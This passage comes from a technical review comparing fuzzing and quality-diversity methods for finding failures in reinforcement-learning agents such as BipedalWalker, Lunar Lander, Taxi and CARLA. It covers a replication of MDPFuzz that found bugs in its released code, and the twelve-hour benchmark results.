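| Taxi | Positions of the taxi and passenger, and the destination | Number of actions before pickup and from pickup to drop-off | The taxi hits a wall or attempts something illegal, such as dropping off a passenger it doesn't have |

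If the lander left the screen without touching down, they used its last recorded position and speed.

The quality value plays a slightly different role in each task. For the walker, two runs in the same cell have made similar progress on average, so the 100-point penalty for falling often determines which one has the lower reward. Choosing the run with the lower reward therefore comes close to choosing the one that failed. Reward is a better guide within a cell than in a search that ranks all courses together, where a slow but safe run could displace one that fell near the end of the course.

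Unlike MDPFuzz, MAP-Elites also mutates failing inputs. A failing input will usually become the one kept in its cell, and the program can then mutate it repeatedly. Many of the near-copies will fail too, so this should raise the failure count whether or not the grid has helped the search find new types of behaviour.

### Failures found in 5,000 tests

Mazouni and colleagues ran MAP-Elites, Novelty Search, MDPFuzz and random testing for 5,000 tests each and repeated every experiment ten times. MAP-Elites and MDPFuzz used random inputs for their first 1,000 tests. Novelty Search used 50 generations of 100 inputs and measured novelty by the three nearest neighbors. The table shows how many more or fewer distinct failing inputs each method found than random testing did. The gains for Lunar Lander and the 12% gain for Taxi are the largest they observed.

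| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar Lander | +206% | +152% | About the same |
| Taxi | +12% | −23% | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on all three tasks. Mazouni and colleagues had expected quality-diversity search to stay competitive on failure counts, and MAP-Elites did better than that. But the Taxi result for Novelty Search shows that searching for diversity can also reduce the number of failures found. Mazouni and colleagues conclude that complex, specialized fuzzers such as MDPFuzz are not always necessary.

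The gain on the walker is moderate. At a failure rate of 1.6%, random testing would find about 80 failures, and a method with a 30% advantage would find 104. MDPFuzz would find 94 and Novelty Search 125.

Lunar Lander gives the most impressive figures, but it's also the easiest of the three to search exhaustively. Its input is only two numbers, so 5,000 tests could cover the whole square of possible forces with a grid of 70 by 70 points. Because the forces are continuous, small changes to one that causes a crash can also produce as many distinct failing inputs as the budget allows. Such near-copies probably account for part of MAP-Elites' 206%, although its failures in Lunar Lander also occupied far more cells of the behavior grid than those of random testing.

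Mazouni and colleagues suspect that MDPFuzz only matched random testing on Lunar Lander because the settings of its density model did not suit the task. That is plausible given how sensitive the model's threshold is, so the result is weak evidence against coverage guidance in general. They also consider Taxi a toy problem, unlike the complex environments MDPFuzz was built for.

All these comparisons give each method the same number of runs and do not count the time spent choosing them. When Kang and colleagues instead gave every method twelve hours, their quality-diversity fuzzer, QDFuzz, found slightly fewer failures on the walker than random testing did.

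### Novelty without quality

Novelty Search had the best result on the walker but did worse than MAP-Elites on the other two tasks. Its results on Lunar Lander also varied widely between repetitions. Mazouni and colleagues therefore advise against it as a general testing method.

Taxi shows how searching for novelty can fail. Its descriptor counts the actions before and after pickup, so Novelty Search looks for trips of unusual length. A long trip gives the agent more chances to make a mistake, but an unusually short one doesn't, and the agent may have learned to handle both well. MAP-Elites used the same descriptor and still found up to 12% more failures than random testing, presumably because the low rewards of failed trips guided its search towards them.

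The choice of descriptor matters even more. For the walker, Mazouni and colleagues repeated the experiment with four pairs of descriptors, which included the force on the joints, the angle and speed of the hips, and how often both legs left the ground together. Novelty Search found about 90% more failures than random testing with the best pair and about 20% fewer with the worst. MAP-Elites varied less, finding between 11.5% and 30% more failures than random testing.

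Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because a fifth of MAP-Elites' tests were random inputs, which pulls its total toward that of random testing. If only the other 4,000 tests counted, its range would be about 14% to 38%, still far narrower than that of Novelty Search. The random start may matter more for the variation between repetitions. Mazouni and colleagues attribute that variation to Novelty Search's dependence on its initial population, which had 100 inputs, compared with 1,000 for MAP-Elites. With a larger initial population, Novelty Search might have varied less between repetitions, even without a quality value.

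According to Mazouni and colleagues, MAP-Elites gives steady results because it keeps mutating the worst-performing run in each cell, and so relies mostly on quality. If so, a search that simply minimized reward might find as many failures without any grid. The experiment shows that adding quality to novelty makes the results more reliable, but it didn't include a reward-minimizing search, so it doesn't show how much novelty adds to quality.

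With its least suitable descriptors, MAP-Elites also did slightly worse than MDPFuzz, whose 17% advantage doesn't depend on the choice of descriptor. Other researchers had designed all four pairs of descriptors for this robot, and all were sensible measures of walking. A tester with a new kind of agent might well choose worse descriptors.

These results suggest that relying on novelty alone is risky in curiosity-driven testing, but they aren't direct evidence against CureFuzz. CureFuzz also uses reward, and its prediction error covers all the state variables, so the tester doesn't have to pick two of them. But the scaling of those variables still affects which states count as new.

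### What a descriptor leaves out

Even a sensible descriptor can miss a difference that matters to the tester. Mazouni and colleagues, for example, averaged the body angle over the whole run. Suppose a robot walks upright for 290 steps and then tips backwards for the last ten, at an average angle of −45 degrees. Its average for the run is −1.5 degrees. If it tips forwards by the same amount instead, the average is +1.5 degrees. If the tester divides the range from −90 to +90 degrees into 45 bins, both averages fall in the middle bin, which runs from −2 to +2 degrees. If the robot also travelled a similar distance in both runs, the two falls would share a cell, and MAP-Elites would keep only one of them. A descriptor that used only the last few states would separate them.

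The descriptor for Lunar Lander has a similar limitation, because it records only the first contact with the ground. If a craft touches down gently beside the landing pad and then crashes while moving toward it, the descriptor does not record the crash.

Lehman and Stanley acknowledged that a measure of novelty, like an objective, has to fit its domain. They thought their method best suited to problems where behaviour can be described intuitively. An engineer can suggest several good descriptors for a walking robot or a lander within minutes. Good descriptors for a car in traffic are much harder to find, because the important facts may be the gap to a particular vehicle or the moment the driver began to brake.

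### Descriptors that nobody designs by hand

In 2024, Mazouni and colleagues listed generic descriptors, learned descriptors and environments that involve chance as future work. In their first study, they had fixed the simulator's random numbers so that every input produced exactly one run. This made each descriptor well defined, but the search could find only failures that occur with that one sequence of random numbers.

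Chance causes two problems for an archive. The same input can lead to different behaviors, so it doesn't belong to a single cell. An input can also take a cell because of one unlucky run and keep it even if the agent nearly always does well on that input. Running each input several times helps with both problems. If an agent fails on an input 20% of the time, ten runs have an 89% chance of showing at least one failure, compared with 20% for a single run. At ten runs per input, however, a budget of 5,000 runs covers only 500 inputs.

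In *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing* (2026), Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues extended the method to environments of this kind and used the repeated runs to define a generic behaviour descriptor that requires no knowledge of the task. A tester could, for example, describe an input by how often the agent fails on it and how much the reward varies. Courses on which the walker always falls would then go in a different cell from those on which it falls one time in ten, and the same descriptor would work for a lander or a taxi.

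They compared two quality-diversity algorithms with an established policy-testing method in three environments, and examined the effects of the descriptor and the number of runs per input. They found that quality-diversity search made the faults more diverse "without significantly reducing fault discovery", and that it could work with the generic descriptor, which helps testers who can't design their own. The claim about fault discovery is more modest than the one from 2024, when MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing on every task, so the case for the method now depends more on the diversity of the faults it finds.

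Researchers who use quality-diversity search to find policies have gone further in replacing handmade descriptors. *Diversity Through Occupancy Measure* describes a policy by its occupancy measure, how much of its time the agent spends in each part of the state space. On four walking and maze problems, MAP-Elites did about as well with this description as with descriptors designed for each problem, and better than with an established generic one. In testing, this would bring the method back toward state coverage, since two runs would count as different if they visited different states. The measure ignores the order in which states are visited, as do the averages that Mazouni and colleagues used for the walker.

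*AutoQD* (2025) also discovers diverse behaviors automatically. One of its experiments tests whether this diversity is useful in practice. It changes the mass in the simulation and counts how many policies in each collection still earn at least 90%, or at least 70%, of the best original return. Many policies in a diverse collection do badly after the change, which is acceptable because an engineer needs only a few that adapt. A tester could apply a similar check to an archive of failures, for instance by testing whether agents retrained on it cope better with new courses.

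Both of these methods look for good policies, so their success doesn't show that the same descriptors would help to find failures. Automatic descriptors may also be harder to interpret. A developer knows immediately what kind of failure a cell contains if it stands for hard touchdowns to the left of the landing pad, but has to watch the runs to find out if it stands for a range of values on a learned scale.

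A behaviour descriptor is also limited to one agent. The course that makes one walker fall backwards may give another no trouble, so an archive built for the first won't necessarily be a varied test suite for the second. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) address this with a general descriptor of test cases, divided into cells as in quality-diversity search. They use it to build test suites that developers can reuse on different agents.

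## The case for doing without a novelty score

A density model, a curiosity score and a grid of behaviors all require the fuzzer to compute how unfamiliar each run was. A simpler fuzzer can skip that step and use the time to run more tests. It mutates the seeds whose outcomes change most under a small perturbation, and it keeps any passing input on which the agent earns less reward than it did on the parent input.

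The best evidence for this approach comes from Mazouni and Gotlieb's replication of MDPFuzz. Their coverage-free fuzzer is MDPFuzz without the density model, so the tester doesn't have to choose a number of curves, a threshold or an update weight. Pang and colleagues had compared the same two designs and found that the density model helped a great deal, but Mazouni and Gotlieb found that it mostly didn't help.

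### What a novelty score has to earn

A fuzzer's yield is the product of two factors:

failures per hour = failures per test × tests per hour

If a run takes t seconds and scoring its novelty takes c seconds, scoring finds more failures in the same total time only if it multiplies failures per test by more than 1 + c/t. Pang and colleagues measured c as 0.25 seconds for CARLA runs that took about 12 seconds each, so an increase of about 2% in failures per test would make up for the scoring time. If scoring also took 0.25 seconds on a walker whose runs last 0.1 seconds, it would have to multiply failures per test by 3.5.

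The density rule also uses simulator time, because it makes MDPFuzz store more seeds and each one needs an extra run to measure its sensitivity.

A fuzzer that follows the algorithm published by Pang and colleagues can't run out of seeds, because nothing in the algorithm removes a seed from the corpus. Seeds did run out in their ACAS Xu experiment, which suggests the objection that the simpler fuzzer may run out too, but their program must have removed seeds under some rule that the pseudocode leaves out.

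### Problems in the original code

Mazouni and Gotlieb began with the code that Pang and colleagues had released, found several bugs in it, and wrote to them about the differences between the code and the paper.

The worst bugs were in Cooperative Navigation, the three-agent game. The program stored each seed as a reference to the live game state, when it should have stored a copy of the agents' starting positions. The seed therefore changed as the agents moved, and by the end of a run it was the final state, in which the agents had either collided or finished their task. Mutating such a state tends to produce a very short run.

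Another bug affected the sensitivity measurement in the same game. The program calculated a perturbed starting position but never reset the game to it. Fixing only the first bug would have made the program run the same input twice and always measure a sensitivity of zero. With both bugs present, the second run presumably started where the first had ended, so the energies that guided the search had little to do with small perturbations.

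In BipedalWalker, someone had disabled the lines that make sure a mutated course differs from its parent. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that, as a result, about 20% of mutations changed nothing, so those tests repeated courses the fuzzer had already run.

The code also departed from the published density model. It capped the density ratios, which Mazouni and Gotlieb took to be a deliberate simplification. It updated the model of pairs with only a tenth of a run's states, and the model of single states with only the first state. Pang and colleagues defended these partial updates as a good trade-off between efficiency and accuracy, and said that the mixtures were not powerful enough to estimate long sequences.

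Training the model only on first states seems hard to justify for the walker, which starts every run on flat ground in nearly the same posture. The model would then assign most later states a very low density. Because the formula divides by this density, many of the ratios would reach the cap of 1, and the fuzzer would treat those steps as completely familiar.

The released code's settings also differed from the paper's. The code used an update weight of 0.1 for every task and a single curve for Cooperative Navigation. Pang and colleagues confirmed that they had used ten curves, a threshold of 0.01 and an update weight of 0.01, and said they had changed the code later for testing and debugging. They also confirmed that they had built each corpus by sampling for two hours, but did not explain why the code specified a number of inputs instead.

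Pang and colleagues had used a version of the fuzzer without density to show that coverage guidance works, but that version was missing for every task except BipedalWalker. Even there, the program computed the densities and then did not use them. When asked about the missing versions, Pang and colleagues suggested changing the condition for keeping an input. A fuzzer changed in this way still spends time computing novelty scores without benefiting from them.

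Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original comparison used such a fuzzer. This would explain why the simpler version had no speed advantage. It would not explain why that version found far fewer failures, since both versions would have completed about the same number of tests per hour.

### Repeating the twelve-hour experiment

Mazouni and Gotlieb restored the published settings and the two-hour sampling stage. For each task, they also wrote a coverage-free version that actually skipped the density calculations. They then ran the code with and without the bug fixes, three times for each version. They kept the original twelve-hour budget except on CARLA, where they doubled it because runs were slow on their machine.

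With the bugs fixed, the coverage-free fuzzer found more failures than MDPFuzz on ACAS Xu, BipedalWalker and Cooperative Navigation, but fewer on CARLA. Fixing the BipedalWalker mutations did not change the result.

In Cooperative Navigation, MDPFuzz won with the original code and when Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed only the storage of seeds, but it lost once they fixed both bugs. Fixing both also cut the number of completed tests by more than half, as one would expect if the buggy program had been starting many runs from finished games. Since only the buggy versions reproduced the published result, Mazouni and Gotlieb conclude that the bugs were present in the original evaluation. That seems likely, and it removes one of the original experiments as evidence for density guidance.

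Speed accounts for part of the coverage-free fuzzer's lead. On the three tasks it won, it ran as many tests in less than six hours as MDPFuzz ran in twelve. But it was also ahead on these tasks from the start, which suggests that MDPFuzz was not choosing better inputs.

The CARLA result is the best remaining evidence for the density model. MDPFuzz found more failures than the coverage-free fuzzer with considerably fewer tests. The coverage-free fuzzer ran as many tests in 16 hours as MDPFuzz did in 24. But the experiment was repeated only three times and traffic varies between runs, so the difference in failures could be due to chance.

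### A new implementation on seven tasks

Mazouni and Gotlieb then rewrote both fuzzers from scratch, following the published pseudocode and leaving out the cap and the partial updates. They added Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi to the four original tasks, and random testing as a baseline. Every method had 5,000 tests, of which the fuzzers used 1,000 to build their corpus. The results are medians over five repetitions, or three for CARLA.

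With equal numbers of tests, the coverage-free fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on all seven tasks, but the difference was clear on only two. It found 175% more failures on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA. The ACAS Xu figure is imprecise because the coverage-free fuzzer's results there varied widely between repetitions. These results don't fully support Mazouni and Gotlieb's claim that the coverage-free fuzzer "systematically outperforms" MDPFuzz.

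On CARLA, MDPFuzz won with the released code but lost with the new implementation. The undocumented changes may have helped it win, since the cap lowers scores and could have let MDPFuzz keep more inputs than the published formula would allow. Chance is at least as likely an explanation.

Both fuzzers beat random testing on six of the seven tasks, so the parts they share seem to help. The experiment doesn't show which part matters, because Mazouni and Gotlieb never removed the sensitivity score, which requires an extra run for every seed. A fuzzer that drew its seeds at random and kept only the reward rule might have done as well. Anyone who argues for less time on guidance would have reason to test that version too.

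The result for Taxi also depends on how failures are counted. Mazouni and colleagues counted distinct failing inputs in their fault-diversity experiments, and MDPFuzz did worse than random testing on Taxi. Taxi has a limited number of starting situations, so a fuzzer can hit the same one repeatedly, which may be why MDPFuzz does better in one study than in the other.

Lunar Lander was the exception, with all three methods performing about equally. It was also the hardest task, with a failure rate of about 0.5%. Mazouni and Gotlieb expected similar results if failures were spread evenly over the possible starting forces, so they ran four million evenly spaced inputs to check the distribution. The failures were concentrated in certain regions, including one corner, but neither fuzzer had taken advantage of this.

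A likely reason is that these fuzzers can only return to the parent after a crash, and the parent may lie outside the dense region. MAP-Elites, which does mutate failing inputs, easily beat random testing on its version of this task. If this is the reason, letting failures into the corpus could improve the coverage-free fuzzer without a novelty score, although it would also produce more near-copies.

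Density guidance is supposed to lead the search to different kinds of failure, so a tester might accept fewer failures in return for more variety. Mazouni and Gotlieb plotted each method's failures in two dimensions. On BipedalWalker, Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, all three methods' failures were spread in much the same way. On CARLA and Cooperative Navigation, random testing's failures were widely scattered, while both fuzzers' failures were clustered. The density model did not stop MDPFuzz from concentrating on a few areas on those two. Such plots can distort distances badly, especially for CARLA, where the input had 406 numbers.

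### Equal tests and equal time

Suppose one fuzzer finds 100 failures in twelve hours and another finds 60. The second may choose worse inputs, or it may choose better ones but run half as many. If it is only slow, a faster computer or better code could fix the problem.

Giving both fuzzers the same number of tests settles which explanation is right, because the time spent choosing inputs no longer counts. This comparison favors the density score, yet the score still did not increase the number of failures found. Making the calculation faster would therefore not have been enough.

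Calculating densities also more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA, so MDPFuzz spent longer on this calculation than on running the agent. Pang and colleagues had described the overhead as modest, which is fair for CARLA, where the simulator takes most of the time.

Comparing equal numbers of tests can mislead in the other direction, since a tester with a fast simulator cares about hours, not the number of runs. Lin and colleagues measured both, and the table shows the average time and number of tests needed to find a first failure.

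| Agent | Tests, MDPFuzz | Tests, random | Seconds, MDPFuzz | Seconds, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 2,341 | 492 | 466 | 15 |
| Lunar Lander | 616 | 533 | 93 | 13 |
| Mountain Car | 96 | 2,177 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| Humanoid (density model off) | 1,268 | 1,261 | 400 | 393 |

On Mountain Car, MDPFuzz needed about one test for every 23 that random testing needed, but each test took ten times as long, so it used nearly half as much time overall. On Lunar Lander, it needed only 16% more tests than random testing but took seven times as long. If each test meant driving a real car, the number of tests would matter far more than these running times.

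In the Humanoid row, MDPFuzz with its density model off, which is essentially the coverage-free fuzzer, did no better than random testing on either measure. This result concerns only the first failure, and it doesn't contradict the replication, which did not include Humanoid. But it suggests that sensitivity and reward are not enough for every agent, particularly one whose rewards are a poor guide to its failures.

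A budget of 5,000 tests may also be too small for novelty to show its benefit. In the original ACAS Xu experiment, the density model pulled ahead only after four hours. At the rate Pang and colleagues reported, four hours allows about 54,000 mutated inputs, more than ten times the replication's whole budget. The coverage-free fuzzer also won in the twelve-hour reproduction, which largely answers this objection for ACAS Xu. But that comparison was for equal time, not equal numbers of tests, so a late benefit per test remains possible.

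### The parameter study

To check whether bad settings explained MDPFuzz's loss, Mazouni and Gotlieb tried novelty thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and found little effect. Most density scores were either close to zero or enormous, so moving the threshold between 0.01 and 1 reclassified few runs.

They then tried twenty combinations of the number of curves (6 to 14) and the update weight γ (up to 0.2). No combination was best across the tasks, and most differences were small. Smaller values sometimes did slightly better, as 6 curves and a γ of 0.05 did on CARLA and Cooperative Navigation.

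This is good evidence that ordinary tuning won't fix MDPFuzz. But the study didn't change how the score multiplies hundreds of ratios, or try a model with a long memory. With γ at 0.05, a single 300-step run reduces the weight of earlier data to less than a millionth of what it was. For earlier data to keep half its weight after 1,000 such runs, γ would have to be about 0.000002, and Mazouni and Gotlieb tested nothing below 0.01. So most of their models would have compared each new run with little more than the last one they had learned from.

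### How far the result reaches

The replication refutes the claim that MDPFuzz's density model generally helps find more failures, but it doesn't refute novelty guidance in general. Mazouni and Gotlieb advise against this particular coverage model and say that a broader conclusion about coverage guidance needs more research. They also acknowledge that studying the original code first may have influenced their implementation.

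*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* similarly replicated a method that uses reinforcement learning to train the tester instead of the system under test. Under the original settings, and with a flaw in how collisions were measured corrected, the method did no better than random testing. The study then changed the learning algorithm and removed parts of the reward that gave the tester conflicting signals. The new version beat random testing, so the first result reflected a bad implementation of a workable idea.

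Curiosity might be a similar improvement over density, since its score doesn't reach the same extremes. CureFuzz's ablation also seems to contradict the replication directly, because CureFuzz without curiosity performed worse than MDPFuzz on four of five agents.

### Explaining the conflict with CureFuzz

If the density model adds nothing, MDPFuzz should perform about as well as the coverage-free fuzzer. CureFuzz without curiosity also relies on reward and sensitivity, so it should then roughly match MDPFuzz. But it did much worse, and lack of time can't be the reason, because removing the curiosity networks reduces the computation needed.

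Part of the answer may be that CureFuzz without curiosity still differs from the coverage-free fuzzer. It measures sensitivity by comparing final states instead of rewards, and it keeps the exponential reward term. If the scaling factor α were 0.1, this term would be 148 times as large for a seed that earned 50 points less than another. The search could then spend nearly all its time on a few seeds. The coverage-free fuzzer has no such term, so it may not need curiosity to spread its search over more seeds.

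The way each program removes seeds could matter even more. CureFuzz appears to remove a seed once it has produced a failure, and MDPFuzz's original experiments must have removed seeds in some way too. When the corpus is shrinking, a rule that admits more inputs keeps the search going, whether or not those inputs are novel. Without the curiosity rule, CureFuzz would add fewer replacements and could run out of seeds long before the twelve hours ended. The new implementation by Mazouni and Gotlieb never removes a seed, so its coverage-free version can't fail in this way. This difference would explain both results without assuming that curiosity measures novelty better than density does, but it is an untested guess.

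Bugs in the released MDPFuzz package may also have contributed, since He and colleagues used it as their baseline and reused its mutation code. Their comparisons are hard to trust for Cooperative Navigation, where fixing the bugs reversed the result of the replication. The bugs are a weaker explanation for the other agents, because the faulty mutations made no difference on the walker, and Mazouni and Gotlieb reported no comparable bugs in CARLA or ACAS Xu.

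Neither study compared CureFuzz with the coverage-free fuzzer using the same number of tests and the same rule for retiring seeds. Kang and colleagues came closer in their 2026 benchmark, where they used an updated MDPFuzz because of the replication. They describe its guidance as lightweight and driven by sensitivity, but don't say whether the density model was switched on.

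## Which methods find more failures in the same time

Mazouni and Gotlieb's replication compared MDPFuzz with a simpler version of itself and with random testing, but not with methods that use curiosity or an archive of behaviors. Kang and colleagues made that comparison in a July 2026 benchmark. They ran MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, G-Model, SeqDivFuzz, QDFuzz and random testing for twelve hours each on the same agents and hardware, and repeated every campaign five times.

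### What counts as a failure in the benchmark

The three tasks are Mountain Car, BipedalWalker and CARLA. In Mountain Car, a run fails if the car doesn't reach the top of the hill within 200 steps. The CARLA agent is a published driving policy called Roach. Given 1,000 random inputs each, the three agents failed on 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of them, respectively.

The initial corpus is fixed at 10,000 seeds for Mountain Car, 1,000 for the walker and 100 for CARLA. In Mountain Car the fuzzers change only the starting position, not the velocity, to avoid creating invalid inputs such as a car standing still at the bottom of the valley. Each method uses the settings its developers recommend. The counts include only failures on inputs that the second policy could handle.

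Kang and colleagues count "unique crashes", loosely defined as failures that differ in either the initial state or the trajectory. A car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different starting positions counts twice, on the grounds that it may have misjudged the situation in one run and reacted too slowly in the other. The count doesn't check whether this happened. Almost any change to an input changes the trajectory a little, so the rule removes little beyond exact repeats. In Mountain Car, where an input is just a position and a velocity, thousands of "unique" failures must be close neighbors. The figures are best read as numbers of failing inputs and are a poor guide to the number of faults.

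### The counts

The table gives the average number of failures per campaign. The percentages are standard deviations relative to the average.

| Method | Mountain Car | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 ± 1.8% | 11,945 ± 9.1% | 291 ± 55.1% |
| Random testing | 5,731 ± 2.7% | 8,026 ± 0.9% | 157 ± 4.5% |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 ± 1.6% | 7,330 ± 3.4% | 195 ± 68.2% |
| G-Model | 1,210 ± 3.3% | 1,050 ± 4.6% | 188 ± 9.4% |
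| CureFuzz | 1,045 ± 2.0% | 1,000 ± 0.0% | 140 ± 41.6% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 ± 3.7% | 97 ± 7.2% | 77 ± 66.9% |

MDPFuzz found the most failures on all three tasks, but only its lead on the walker is both large and clear. On Mountain Car, it found 130 more failures than random testing, which is close to a tie because the standard deviation of random testing's results was about 155.

MDPFuzz's lead on CARLA is large but uncertain. Its failure count has a standard deviation of 55%, or about 160 failures, so the average over five campaigns has a standard error of about 72. Its lead over random testing is 134 failures, a little less than two standard errors. The number of tests MDPFuzz completed on CARLA also varied by a third between campaigns, while for every other method it varied by less than 4%. Kang and colleagues don't explain this, and some of the campaigns may have run into technical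 trouble.

G-Model's lead over random testing on CARLA is much smaller, at 31 failures, but the statistical evidence for it is stronger because both methods gave consistent results.

Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz's advantage over every other method is statistically significant. However, they give one ranking for all three tasks together, so the test doesn't establish a lead on each task. Five campaigns per task are too few for a two-sided signed-rank test to reach the usual 5% level. Even if one method won all five, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance alone would be 1 in 16, or about 6%.

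Kang and colleagues ran the same twelve-hour campaigns on the walker again as the starting point for a retraining experiment. This time MDPFuzz found 8,952 failures, random testing 4,399 and QDFuzz 2,418. Random testing found little more than half as many failures as before, which is odd because it has nothing to tune. A busier computer could be the reason, but the paper doesn't give one. MDPFuzz was well ahead both times, so its first place on the walker looks solid. QDFuzz fell from 91% of random testing's count to 55%, so their earlier near-tie looks unreliable.

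### Speed against choice of inputs

The next table splits each count into the number of tests and the failure rate, both divided by the values for random testing. An entry of 0.81 × 1.84 means that the fuzzer ran 0.81 times as many tests as random testing and that each test was 1.84 times as likely to fail.

| Method | Mountain Car | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 0.71 × 1.44 | 0.81 × 1.84 | 0.80 × 2.31 |
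| QDFuzz | 0.72 × 1.32 | 0.30 × 3.08 | 0.92 × 1.36 |
| G-Model | 0.39 × 0.54 | 0.23 × 0.58 | 1.00 × 1.20 |
| CureFuzz | 0.14 × 1.32 | 0.20 × 0.63 | 0.93 × 0.96 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 0.14 × 1.32 | 0.02 × 0.73 | 0.87 × 0.56 |

Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's success largely to its speed. Speed helps explain why it beat the slower fuzzers, but not why it beat random testing, which ran more tests on every task. MDPFuzz found more failures than random testing because a larger share of its tests failed. On the walker, 3.3% of MDPFuzz's tests failed, compared with 1.8% for random testing.

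QDFuzz chose its inputs even better. On the walker, 5.6% of its tests failed, the highest rate of any method. It lost only because it took about 0.33 seconds per test, compared with 0.12 for MDPFuzz and 0.10 for random testing. If each run of the simulator took five seconds, the extra time of about 0.2 seconds would matter little, and QDFuzz might well have come first. This agrees with the earlier finding by Mazouni and colleagues that MAP-Elites beat both MDPFuzz and random testing on the walker when every method had the same number of tests.

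The split also casts doubt on one of the benchmark's main conclusions. Kang and colleagues argue that guidance matters more as tasks become more complex, citing QDFuzz, which ranked third on the two simpler tasks and second on CARLA. But QDFuzz's advantage per test was smaller on CARLA than on the walker, 1.36 against 3.08. It moved up because a CARLA run takes about 18 seconds, so the time it spends choosing inputs barely reduces the number of tests it can run. MDPFuzz and G-Model did have a larger advantage per test on CARLA than on the other tasks, so the claim may still be right for them. Because the benchmark's only complex task is also its only slow one, it can't separate the effect of complexity from that of simulation time.

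Of the two, simulation time is easier for a tester to act on. On CARLA, every method ran at least 80% as many tests as random testing, and G-Model matched random testing even though it repeatedly retrains a diffusion model. On a simulator as slow as CARLA, a method should be judged almost entirely by how well it chooses inputs.

SeqDivFuzz is an exception because it tries to run more tests by ending familiar runs early. On CARLA, where this could save the most time, it completed 13% fewer tests than random testing, and its failure rate was little more than half as high. The low rate may be because it sometimes ends a run before the collision. On the walker, it completed only 7,413 tests, a sixtieth of random testing's total. Kang and colleagues blame the time it spends computing coverage, and add that coverage may have little to do with failure.

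### When the failures arrive

A tester may not want to wait twelve hours, so it matters how early each method finds its failures. Kang and colleagues measure this by plotting the running total of failures against time and computing the area under the curve. If random testing had found its 8,026 failures on the walker at a perfectly steady pace over twelve hours, the area would be half of 8,026 × 12, or 48,156. The actual area was 48,439, so the pace was nearly steady, as expected.

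On the walker, QDFuzz had an area of 54,275, larger than random testing's, although it ended with fewer failures. It must have been ahead for much of the campaign and then slowed down. The same happened on Mountain Car. Judging by these campaigns, a tester with only a few hours would probably have found more failures with QDFuzz than with random testing. MDPFuzz had the largest area on all three tasks, with 77,815 on the walker.

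The benchmark's other efficiency measure is harder to interpret. It is supposed to give the average number of mutations a method needs for each failure, and for MDPFuzz on Mountain Car it is about one. But MDPFuzz ran 446,376 tests there to find 5,861 failures, or 76 tests per failure. The measure probably counts the successive mutations between a failing input and its original seed, and ignores mutations that didn't lead to a failure. A low value would then mean that failures lie close to the seeds, but the fuzzer could still need many tests to find them.

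### Which MDPFuzz won

MDPFuzz is the best-known coverage-guided fuzzer for agents, but its win supports state coverage only if the "updated version" that Kang and colleagues ran computed densities.

The software's name doesn't show whether Kang's team used the density model, because the same program can fuzz with or without it, according to *Replicate of MDPFuzz*, the download page for the replication's code on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The published paper suggests that the density model was off, but this is an inference. The code that Kang's team released with the benchmark should show which option they chose.

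MDPFuzz's speed is the best clue that the benchmark ran it without its density model. When Mazouni and Gotlieb switched the density model on, the total running time more than doubled on every task except CARLA. If that held in the benchmark, MDPFuzz could have run at most half as many walker tests as random testing, or about 222,000, but it ran 359,000. On Mountain Car the limit would be about 313,000, and it ran 446,000. Lin and colleagues tested MDPFuzz with its density model on and found that each Mountain Car test took about ten times as long as a random one, compared with 1.4 times as long in the benchmark. A faster way of computing densities could produce the same figures, but nothing in the paper suggests that anyone wrote one.

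MDPFuzz's guidance is also described as lightweight, and Kang and colleagues contrast it with SeqDivFuzz, which loses time to coverage calculations. This suggests that MDPFuzz was not computing coverage.

If MDPFuzz ran with its density model off, the benchmark's winner was effectively the coverage-free fuzzer, which supports leaving out a novelty score. If the model was on, the result is still little evidence for coverage guidance, because the benchmark didn't include a version of MDPFuzz without it. Either way, the gain over random testing seems to come from mutating sensitive seeds and keeping inputs that lower the reward, though the benchmark doesn't separate the effects of the two.

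### Why CureFuzz stopped at 1,000

CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures from 1,000 seeds in every walker campaign, which suggests that the released program stops using a seed after its first failure. The published algorithm does not include this step. Kang and colleagues report that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz ran out of seeds within four hours on Mountain Car and within eight hours on the walker.

The retirement rule is an inference from the totals, but other figures partly support it. In the campaigns for the retraining experiment, CureFuzz found between 785 and 804 failures on each of seven agents, the original walker and six retrained versions, while MDPFuzz's count ranged from 6,763 to 11,702. CureFuzz's total hardly depended on the agent, as we would expect if there were a ceiling. It is unclear why the ceiling was near 800 here rather than 1,000.

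The other two tasks don't fit a simple rule of one failure per seed. On CARLA, CureFuzz averaged 140 failures from 100 initial seeds, so either a seed can fail more than once or seeds added during fuzzing can fail too. On Mountain Car, it stopped after 1,045 failures from 10,000 seeds. If it retired seeds only after a failure, it would have kept mutating the rest, so it must also drop seeds for some other reason, perhaps after a fixed number of attempts. The rules may also differ between environments, since the README on GitHub lists a separate folder for each.

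On Mountain Car, CureFuzz ran 86,480 tests and found 1,045 failures, while SeqDivFuzz, which measures novelty in a completely different way, ran 86,868 and found 1,048. Two such different searches are unlikely to agree to within half a percent on both figures by chance. Both programs probably work through the seeds under much the same rule, and that rule determined the result. If so, we can learn almost nothing from these figures about curiosity or sequence diversity.

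The early stop may also explain why CureFuzz ran so few tests. Kang and colleagues suggest instead that training the curiosity network slows it down. CureFuzz's area under the curve on the walker is only 1,474. If the total had stayed at 1,000 from the eighth hour to the twelfth, those four hours alone would have added 4,000, so the calculation must end when the fuzzer does. If CureFuzz found failures at a steady pace, an area of 1,474 means that it finished after about 2.9 hours. Running 87,379 tests in that time works out to one every 0.12 seconds, the same pace as MDPFuzz. The same estimate for Mountain Car gives 0.075 seconds per test, against 0.069 for random testing.

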